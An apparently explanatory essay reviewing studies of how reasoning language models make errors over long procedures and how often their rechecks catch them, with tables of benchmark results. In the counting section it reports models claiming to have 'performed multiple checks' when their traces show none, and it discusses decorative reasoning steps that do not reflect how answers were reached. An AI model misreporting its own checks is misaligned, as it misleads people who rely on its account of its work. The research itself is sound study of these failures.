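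The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles. Output limits explain less, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the list of 1,023 moves fits easily within the limit. Writing a correct program shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry out a thousand moves itself. All of these models are now well out of date.

### Errors over longer procedures

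A later study, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), mostly avoids both problems because all its puzzles have solutions, most of them short. It tested twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eight families of tasks, including tracking variables in Python code, evaluating logic circuits and navigating websites. The main task was rearranging 8, 12 or 16 numbers by swapping neighbours, as in the example above.

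GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles that needed at most 10 swaps, 43.0% of those needing 21 to 30, and 6.6% of those needing more than 50. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, o3-mini did best of the twelve models, solving 42.1%. A prompt that encouraged longer and more careful reasoning raised no model's accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points.

Small error rates are enough to produce this decline. After a correct step, the chance of an error in the next one was 3.1%. If that rate stayed constant, a model would complete 30 steps without an error about 39% of the time (0.969³⁰). Guo and colleagues argue that the rate rises as the trace gets longer, because the model's attention to the current state becomes more diffuse. Their evidence for that cause is a correlation, and part of it could arise because attention and accuracy both change with length.

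After a step with an error, the chance of an error in the next step was 8.9%. This figure presumably counts only new mistakes, since nearly every later step would be wrong if inherited mistakes counted too. If so, about 91% of the steps that followed a mistake were correct given the line above, like steps 3 and 4 in the example, and rechecking any of them against that line would have found no error.

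Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 failed traces by type:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An element in the wrong position, carried into later steps | 35% |
| The right operation, carried out wrongly | 27% |
| Success declared before reaching the target | 21% |
| Going back to earlier states in a circle | 11% |
| States that cannot exist in the puzzle | 6% |

The exact shares need some caution. The sample began with 2,880 traces, which equals 30 failures for each pairing of the twelve models and eight tasks, but the paper also says that some tasks had too few long problems to supply 30. The classification does not record whether a trace contained a recheck, and most of the reasoning in OpenAI's reasoning models is hidden. The 21% of traces in which the model declared success too early are still informative, because the model either did not compare its final state with the target or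 compared them incorrectly.

### Predicting what a program prints

Tests on code show a wider variety of these mistakes. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to work out the output of 427 Python programs, with 12 inputs for each. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini (which the results tables label GPT-4o). Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. People then read the failed traces and marked the statement where each one first departed from what the program does.

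Nearly half of the roughly 1,400 failures on valid inputs were computation errors. In one, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, which made later terms of the sequence wrong too. The programs the models failed on had fewer branches, on average, than those they got right, which suggests that the main difficulty was calculation rather than the logic of the code.

About 100 failures fell into the category of skipped checks and unsound logic. In one, Claude was looking for the largest prime factor of 13,195 and stopped at 2,639 without testing whether that number is prime. It equals 7 × 13 × 29, so the correct answer was 29.

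In another 116 failures, the model worked through the program correctly and then reported the wrong result. Gemini, for example, reached the string "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". Comparing the answer with the trace would have caught this, whereas catching Claude's mistake required a new calculation. Abdollahi and colleagues do not report how many rechecks the models made, so their study shows some places where checking was missing but not how often the models' checks failed.

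### Checks that confirm a wrong count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Among the 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

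Dai and Fan then retrieved the traces of the models that reason before answering and classified all 697 that ended in a wrong answer.

| What happened in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model counted a copy or numbered list that it had written itself | 247 |
| It attempted a real count but made a slip | 151 |
| It repeated its checks until it ran out of tokens | 140 |
| It named an answer first and then confirmed it with checks | 57 |
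| It found an answer but never delivered it | 55 |
| It described counting or checking without doing any | 47 |

In the 57 traces where the model named an answer first, every later check agreed with it, including checks by supposedly different methods. This agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the same model produced every count with its first answer already in view. The 47 traces that show no work are even weaker evidence. One model wrote that it had "performed multiple checks" and then gave a wrong count, but its trace contained no counting.

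In the 140 traces that ran out of tokens, the model instead counted repeatedly in nearly identical passes and never settled on an answer. It sometimes reached the right number and then abandoned it. A larger token budget did not reliably help. When Dai and Fan gave 16 model configurations four times as many tokens, eight still used them all, on rows of only 40 to 100 items.

The largest group of mistakes resembles the sorting example. A model that writes "1: a, 2: a, 3: a" is counting its own list, which may be shorter or longer than the original row in the question. Counting the list again confirms its length but doesn't test whether it matches that row.

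Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. When the task was to track objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. They think reasoning helps with tracking because a model can write down where an object is after a particular swap and find that note again, whereas in a row of identical letters nothing ties a written "38" to the 38th letter.

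A language model helped classify these traces. Some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, so the table describes only the visible text. In 434 of the 697 traces, the final answer could not have come from that text.

### Long reasoning from a false premise

In mathematics, an early false claim can spread just as a misplaced number can. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of four open models to look for faults in the traces of another model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. The traces came from 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. The panel members listed faults separately, then discussed them. A moderator that saw only the discussion managed it and summarized the result.

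The panel marked 8,711 of about 295,000 steps as faulty and rated 3,681 of them fatal. Among failures of self-monitoring, the most common type was long reasoning on a false premise that the model never corrected, and the panel rated nearly all of those steps fatal. The number of steps overstates the number of separate mistakes, since the panel's averages imply about 2.6 faulty steps per defect. By definition, no check in these traces corrected the false premise, but the classification does not show whether the model never rechecked it or rechecked it and approved it.

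These ratings are the panel's opinions, and nobody verified its descriptions of the faults, but the ratings do correlate with whether the final answer was right. The panel found an average of 2.31 fatal defects in traces with wrong answers and 0.17 in traces with right answers. It found a defect of at least minor severity in 372 of the 384 wrong-answer traces and in 505 of the 1,536 right-answer ones. If any such defect is treated as a sign of a wrong answer, the panel detected 97% of the wrong answers and falsely flagged 33% of the right ones, though some of those false alarms may have been real faults that did not affect the result.

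Nemotron then retried every flagged problem. When it received only the locations of the faults, which another system had identified, it corrected 146 of the 372 wrong answers. It corrected 181 when it also received a description of each fault and its severity, which left more than half still wrong.

### The models of 2026

Current models are much better at long procedures, especially when they have time to reason. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests them on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One task is to count the different arrangements of tokens reachable within a given number of moves, which requires listing them all without repeats. On the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.8% at medium reasoning effort, 57.8% at high effort and 86.2% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 5 scored best at high effort (82.0%) and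 dropped to 72.2% at the highest setting.

These gains are far larger than the 1.2 points that Guo and colleagues got from encouraging longer reasoning. But they did so with a sentence in the prompt, which is a weaker intervention than a higher effort setting, and most of their models were older. When Koussios and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, it still wrote long derivations, but its accuracy across the benchmark was about 26%, roughly the same as guessing. In those derivations, it often stated intermediate counts without properly deriving or checking them.

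Koussios and colleagues also had a model find the first mistake in each of 2,960 failures. As reasoning effort rose, mistakes in searching, drawing conclusions and combining results became less common in the sample, while the number of basic bookkeeping mistakes, such as misreading an arrow or moving tokens wrongly, stayed fairly stable. The sample included at most three failures from each combination of model, task, difficulty and answer type, so it is a better guide to the mix of remaining failures than to how often each kind occurs. The results still suggest that extra reasoning helps least with the simplest mistakes.

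Leading models also fail some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how reliably they handle such tasks. Models from several companies answered incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

One aim of the test is to find out whether models fail such questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. A model that lacks the ability will usually keep failing the same question, while an inconsistent one may get it right once and wrong the next time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of reliability. However, a wrong count of mugs may come from misreading the picture rather than from a procedural error.

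### Why running a program helps

A program avoids the main weakness of written reasoning because the computer stores the state and changes it directly, so the thirtieth operation is as reliable as the first. A few lines of code that apply the four swaps in the sorting example to 4 1 3 5 2 will print 1 5 3 4 2 whatever the model wrote in its reasoning, which makes the program an external check.

When Guo and colleagues gave their models a solver, accuracy on the longer puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The solver found the moves as well as carrying them out, so the gain is probably larger than it would have been if the solver had only executed the model's own plan. Some errors remained where the model passed information to the solver or copied its answer back. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver still fell from 94.2% on the shortest puzzles to 82.3% on the longest.

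Abdollahi and colleagues tested a narrower kind of help on computation errors. They ran each calculation the model had got wrong, then gave the model the correct result and the sound part of its trace. This reduced 439 errors to 181. People had already located the mistakes, so the models did not have to find them. In some of the remaining cases the model did not use the correct value in its reasoning, and in others it used the value but then made a new mistake.

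## Rechecking an answer already reached

Most rechecks in a reasoning trace rely on no program or other outside source. The model reaches an answer, reviews its work in text, and keeps or replaces the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this helps by tracking what happened to each answer after it first appeared. They used eight open reasoning models from 2025, the largest being the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

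Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. It attempted each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME 32 times, each of 83 problems from the AMC (an easier American school competition) four times, and each problem in MATH-500 and OlympiadBench (675 harder competition problems) once.

Kang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to read every trace line by line and find the candidate answers. The model only had to recognise lines that answered the problem or came within one trivial step of doing so, not solve the problem itself. For example, if the problem is to find the last three digits of a number and a line gives the number as 7000456, the candidate is 456. People checked 426 of these candidates and accepted about 94%.

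A program then marked each candidate right or wrong, and Kang and colleagues sorted each pair of successive candidates into one of five types. The examples below use the earlier problem about multiples of 3 or 5, whose answer is 47.

| From one candidate to the next | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 47, 47 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | 53, 53 | Confirmatory |
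| Wrong, then right | 53, 47 | Corrective |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 53, 59 | Neither |
| Right, then wrong | 47, 53 | Neither |

Over 90% of the pairs were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. The pattern held for all eight models.

### What a perfect checker would score

These low percentages don't by themselves show that a model checks its work badly, because even a perfect checker would have a low corrective rate. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 800 problems out of 1,000, and each trace contains five candidate answers, which makes 4,000 pairs of successive answers. A perfect checker would correct each of the 200 wrong answers immediately and keep every right one, so only 200 of the 4,000 pairs, or 5%, would be corrective. A corrective rate of 2% would mean that the model had fixed 80 of its 200 wrong answers, which is a respectable result.

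The way candidates were counted also inflates the confirmatory rate, because gpt-oss-120b was told to record every line that presents an answer, including one that only repeats it after "therefore" or puts it in a box. Two such lines in a row count as a confirmatory recheck even if the model checked nothing between them.

This affects another of the paper's findings, that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. Most of the models did restate their answers more often on the easy problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the 2024 AIME. But all eight models wrote more after their first answer on the AIME than on MATH-500. R1 averaged 3,450 tokens on the AIME and 2,194 on MATH-500.

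### How many wrong answers the rechecks rescued

A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that end up right. The paper's tables give the accuracy of the first and final answers, which is enough to work out a net figure:

net share rescued = (final accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (100% − first accuracy)

The share of wrong first answers that a model corrects is a net figure, because any right answers it changes to wrong ones cancel out some of the corrections. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so it gained 3.5 of a possible 18.8 percentage points, or 19%. The first three columns of the table are averages over the five sets of problems.

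| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share rescued | On MATH-500 | On AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |
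| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |

On balance, about 81% to 93% of the wrong first answers stayed wrong. The models did worst on the 2024 AIME, where they had the most room to improve. The net share of wrong answers corrected there never exceeded 9%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended with slightly fewer right answers than it started with.

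One explanation is that wrong answers to easy problems are often slips, which rechecking can catch, while wrong answers to hard problems more often come from a misunderstanding that carries over into the recheck. But the high figures on MATH-500 may be partly an artefact of how answers were extracted. R1's first answers were wrong in only 4.8% of traces, and its gain was 3.2 points. If the extractor had recorded 3% of first answers in the wrong form, such as "m = 2, n = 3" when the question asks for m + n, those errors would explain nearly the whole gain.

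Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, give some reason to suspect this. They looked at the checks that QwQ and the January 2025 version of R1 made after giving an answer. R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, but all five changes were to the answer's format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

Kang and colleagues report that the text after a model's first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of its tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The averages in their detailed tables imply a slightly lower range of 15% to 41% of tokens. Whether the extra text is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. For Qwen3-8B, the 3.5-point gain reduced the number of wrong answers by almost a fifth.

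### Asking for a better recheck

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the rechecks. They classified the steps in R1's traces and found that when the model reflected, it mostly checked its work for errors. It rarely examined why an attempt had failed or changed its plan as a result. In one of the exceptions, R1 detected that a triangle with an area of 81 could not contain a quadrilateral with an area of 288. It identified that its coordinates came from the code for a diagram that was not drawn to scale, and started again without them.

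They then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace just after that answer. Using worked examples, they prompted the model to look for causes, consider what would have happened under other choices, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of them.

This is a large improvement, but all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment could not show how many right answers the same prompt would turn wrong. The early successes that Huang and colleagues criticised had a similar advantage, because those experiments used the true answer to decide when the model should revise. Chen and colleagues also did not report how many of the 62 answers the model would have corrected by simply trying again. They do report that MiniMax-M2, a newer Chinese model, monitored its own work more effectively than R1.

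### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method misses every correction that a model makes before it first states an answer. If a model miscalculates an angle and fixes it two lines later, the method treats both the error and the fix as part of reaching the first answer. The average share of tokens written before that point ranged from 59% to 85% across the eight models. Some of the models' high accuracy on first answers may therefore be due to self-checking.

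Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined rechecks throughout the trace. They had GPT-5 read traces from four open models, three of which Kang and colleagues had also tested, and label each step in which the model commented on its own reasoning. These reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace. GPT-5 then separated rechecks of an earlier result from "rethinks", in which the model revises its strategy. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks.

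About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed what the model had already written, so up to 15% may have corrected something, compared with the 2% or less that Kang and colleagues found after the first answer. A low rate per recheck doesn't make rechecking useless, because at a 5% rate a trace with 20 rechecks would contain one correction on average.

The true rate is uncertain because the paper gives two quite different estimates. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and had GPT-5 label a recheck as necessary if the recheck found or corrected an error. GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary. This experiment used different problems and excluded GPT-5's unclear cases, which may explain some of the difference. The labels also depend on one model's judgement of another model's text.

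### What happens when the rechecks stop

Removing rechecks tests their value more directly than labelling them does. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced one. In a less strict version, a second small model read the question and decided whether to stop at the first candidate or allow three.

Long and colleagues used a program that inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking whenever their detector found the model starting a recheck. It left the rest of the trace unchanged. In the selective version, the program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in its collection of 10,000 and intervened only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. The table shows the effects on Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of problems.

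| Experiment | What it stopped | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Everything after the first answer | −3.8 points | 29.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | Everything after the first or third answer | −2.9 points | 24.5% |
| Long and colleagues | Every recheck it detected | −1.4 points | 11.4% |
| Long and colleagues | Rechecks it judged unnecessary | +0.5 points | 8.6% |

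Cutting off everything after the first answer lowered the score by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that the same text had appeared to add. Suppressing every detected recheck lowered it much less, even though this affected the whole trace. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to changes of approach, which cutting off the trace also removes but their own method leaves in place. If they are right, much of the benefit after the first answer comes from trying something new rather than rechecking the old work. The comparison is rough, however, because the two teams ran different tests and suppression did not always work. When the inserted sentence was just "No need to check", the model could start checking again several times in a row.

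Full suppression lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.7 for QwQ-32B, so rechecks prevent some errors, but not many. Selective suppression kept accuracy within a point of the original for all three models. The half-point gains for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B are small enough to be due to chance, and the savings were 8–9% of tokens. The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from full suppression on MATH-500. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8% on any test.

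The probabilities a model assigns to words give some indication of which rechecks are worth making. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tended to give a lower probability to the first word of a recheck that merely affirmed earlier work than to the first words of other reflections. They prevented models from writing "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold, which shortened the output of five models by 8–19% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. These results fit Kou and colleagues' finding that "wait" appears more often after faulty reasoning than after sound reasoning.

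### Training on traces with more rechecks

Models trained on traces full of rechecks do very well, which is odd if rechecks correct so little. Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from such traces. They started with traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at one of its first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote it give a final answer. That answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

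This produced six sets of training examples that differed mainly in how much rechecking they contained. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered 3,405 questions, while the set with the shortest covered 6,754. Kang and colleagues then trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate each set.

More rechecking in the examples led to higher accuracy, but mostly through better first answers.

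| Source of the training traces | Total gain, sixth cut over first | From better first answers | From later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 points | 1.15 points |

With Qwen3-8B's traces, the trained models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer, and correction added 0.3 points. With R1's traces, correction contributed almost a third of the gain, so the result is less one-sided than the paper's main text suggests.

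Kang and colleagues suspect that rechecks help a model find a good route the first time by showing it several routes to the same answer, but they did not test this explanation. The examples also gave the models little chance to learn to correct mistakes, because most showed a right answer followed by the same right answer.

A second experiment dealt with that objection. For each of 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had two traces by Qwen3-8B, one in which it corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right one. They trained the same two chat models on mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% corrective traces, and measured how often the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one.

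For Llama, the rate was 5.0% when none of the training examples were corrective and 5.3% when all of them were. For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. The mixtures in between showed no trend, and accuracy hardly changed. Training on thousands of successful corrections had not taught these models to correct themselves, probably because imitation teaches a model what a correction looks like, but the hard part is recognising when an answer is wrong. A trace that contains a correction also contains the mistake, and the model learns to imitate both.

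Reinforcement learning could in principle do better, so Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after it. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, but its later corrections added only 0.1 points more than before. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Rewarding only the final answer could well have this effect, since a model that gets the answer right the first time earns the full reward without correcting anything.

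### Right answers that the model abandons

Continuing to reason can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning traces after every step, forced the model to answer immediately, and looked for cases where a forced answer was right but the final one was wrong. This happened to Qwen3 on 33.3% of 2025 AIME problems and 22.1% of GPQA problems. If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have scored 91.7% on the AIME instead of 58.3%.

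No real model could stop that way, because it would have to know which answer was right. The method also gives a model many chances to reach the right answer by luck. Qwen3's traces on the AIME averaged about 370 steps, and each step was another chance. GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that wavers between four options will often land on the correct one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, the problem was worse on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, which is evidence against pure guessing.

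Their results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same AIME rose from 67.9% at its first candidate answer to 70.8% at the end. But Kang and colleagues counted answers the model had chosen to write down, not answers it was forced to give. Together, the results suggest that models pass through many right guesses without good grounds for them, and seldom abandon a right answer once they have stated it.

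Models do sometimes write the correct answer in their reasoning but give a wrong final answer. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of Japanese riddles, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the trace for 5% of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong and 39% of those that Grok 4 got wrong. The study counts any literal appearance of the answer, so some of these may be passing mentions. Riddle answers also can't be confirmed by calculation, which makes a right idea easier to overlook.

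*TuringSpace* (2026) describes similar cases in much newer models. It examines 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models at interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. A wrong belief typically formed in the first few steps. In one puzzle, a model had to say where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had first picked because it was unsure how far the block would fall. Longer reasoning did not prevent such failures. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of the failed traces and 85% of the longest quarter.

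*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) gives the clearest example of a recheck that found an error without changing the answer. On a competition problem whose answer is 797, QwQ-32B proposed 34, tested it, correctly showed that it failed, and submitted it anyway.

This is a single trace from a study of three models and 15 problems, and Rathva ran the models in a compressed form that may have weakened them. QwQ also had only 505 tokens left, which may have been too few to find another answer. With the same limit, R1-Distill-32B tested its own candidate on this problem and rejected it. The case shows that a model can submit an answer it has just refuted, but not how often this happens.

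### Whether a recheck influences the answer

In all these studies, researchers compared the text of a recheck with the answers before and after it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the text affects the answer at all. They call a step "true thinking" if it does and "decorative" if it doesn't, and they measure the effect with a True-Thinking Score.

To score a step, they cut the trace just after it, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached in the full trace. They repeat this with the step altered, usually by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of the step. They measure that effect once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and then average the two, ignoring their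 signs:

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The two halves test different things. With the earlier steps intact, a large effect means that the model needs the step. With the earlier steps altered, it means that the step can lead the model to its answer without their help. Suppose that a step gives these probabilities, which are invented:

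| Earlier steps | Step intact | Step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. This step had little influence when the earlier steps were reliable, because they already indicated the answer, but it had a strong influence once they became unreliable.

Most steps score far lower. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A 2026 revision of the paper adds tests of newer open models on the MATH problems. The share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, close to 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and close to 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were rechecks. In one passage, where every step scored below 0.005, a model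 had found the side of an octagon to be about 4.142 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked it out again to more decimal places.

Low-scoring steps seem dispensable. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and asked for the answer again, accuracy mostly held up, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, although the paper's summary gives the reduction as 66%.

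### Why a low score does not make a check useless

A recheck that confirms a right answer should leave the answer unchanged. If the model is already 99% sure of 4.14 and the recheck agrees, its confidence can hardly rise. Since most first answers are right, most rechecks by even an excellent checker would have little effect when the earlier steps are intact. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that these rechecks are only for show.

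Altering the recheck does not solve this problem. A model that has already derived an answer soundly should ignore a recheck with random numbers in it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the altered version of a trigonometric check began by multiplying a fraction by 4 for no reason, and the model's confidence in its answer moved by less than a billionth. The model may have ignored the check altogether, or it may have detected that the altered version was nonsense.

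The half of the score with altered earlier steps is more informative, because the model then has a faulty derivation and a sound recheck. If it doesn't follow the recheck, it has failed to use good evidence. But some good checks would score close to zero. For example, in the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the trial on the numbers from 1 to 15 can expose a wrong rule, but it never mentions 47. If the earlier numbers were altered, the trial could not by itself lead the model back to that answer.

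A strong model may be able to answer an easy MATH problem from the question alone, in which case no step will change its confidence much. When a trace reaches the same result in two ways, altering either one may have no effect because the other still supports the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may not capture every way a step influences the result.

A low score is good evidence that a step did not influence this answer, which matters to anyone who reads the trace as an account of how the model reached it. But it is weak evidence about whether the same kind of recheck would have caught a mistake. Testing that requires a trace that contains a mistake, as in experiments with planted errors.

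Zhao and colleagues come closest to such a test in an experiment on steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They recorded that activity at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at a step should make the model take more account of that step, and subtracting it should make the model take less.

In one test, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered AMC problems correctly despite an altered step. Adding the difference to that step made the model answer incorrectly in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker for some other models, and all the figures come from whichever layer of the network gave the best result.

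They then took cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the model's recheck was correct, but the model ignored the recheck and answered wrongly. Steering the model towards the recheck produced the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. This suggests that the text often contained the information needed for a correction and that the model could have used it. Part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. In a related test, where an altered step had misled the model, random changes corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers. The experiment used only cases in which the model had ignored a correct recheck, so it does not show how common such cases are.

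## Recovery from errors planted in the reasoning

When a model rechecks an answer and leaves it unchanged, there may have been nothing to correct, or the model may have missed a mistake. Experimenters remove this ambiguity by writing a known mistake into the model's output and letting the model continue from there, so they can count every failure to correct it. This technique, known as prefilling, works because a language model predicts each word from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Most companies don't allow prefilling on their own models, so most of this research uses open models from 2024 and 2025.

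### One error in two places

A model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same wrong answer either in the user's message, alongside the question, or at the start of the model's own reply. One model objected and gave the right answer when the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began "The answer is 3", it ended the reply without correcting the error.

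Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to 65.2% of school word problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% when it was in the model's own output. Its blind spot on these problems is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over 14 non-reasoning models and three sets of problems was 64.5%.

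The first set has 286 trivial questions. The second has 1,313 word problems from GSM8K, with mistakes that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solutions. The third has 448 harder problems, with mistakes that language models actually made. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models, including their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output.

| Problems | Error in the model's output | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
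|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems, real errors | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models were therefore already capable of correcting most of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Part of the blind spot may come from where the error appears in the conversation. Once a model has answered a trivial question, the most likely next step is to end the reply, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Adding "Wait" after the answer also makes it hard to end the reply there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the error's apparent author from the effect of its position.

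Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many right answers the same word would turn into wrong ones. In an experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, a similar prompt after every first answer made Llama 3.1-8B less accurate overall.

### What training adds

Tsui's explanation is that chat models rarely see corrections during training. The median example in the usual training datasets contains no words or phrases such as "wait", "but" or "hold on". In two datasets of traces written by reasoning models, the median trace contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Part of the difference is because reasoning traces are far longer than chat answers.

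A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own output rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller, but most of the reduction came from the higher accuracy after its own errors.

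This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that training on corrections did not teach the same model to correct itself. But all of their training traces were full of rechecks, while Tsui compared a model trained on reasoning traces with one trained on hardly any. Such traces may teach a model to recheck its work whether or not they contain successful corrections. Kang and colleagues also measured recovery from the models' own mistakes, which are harder to correct than planted ones.

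Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own output. After an error in a word problem, QwQ-32B's next word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. The table compares chat models' average results over the three sets with those of their reasoning counterparts when the error is in the model's own output.

| Chat model | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
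|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (R1, May 2025) |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% (thinking on) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking on) |

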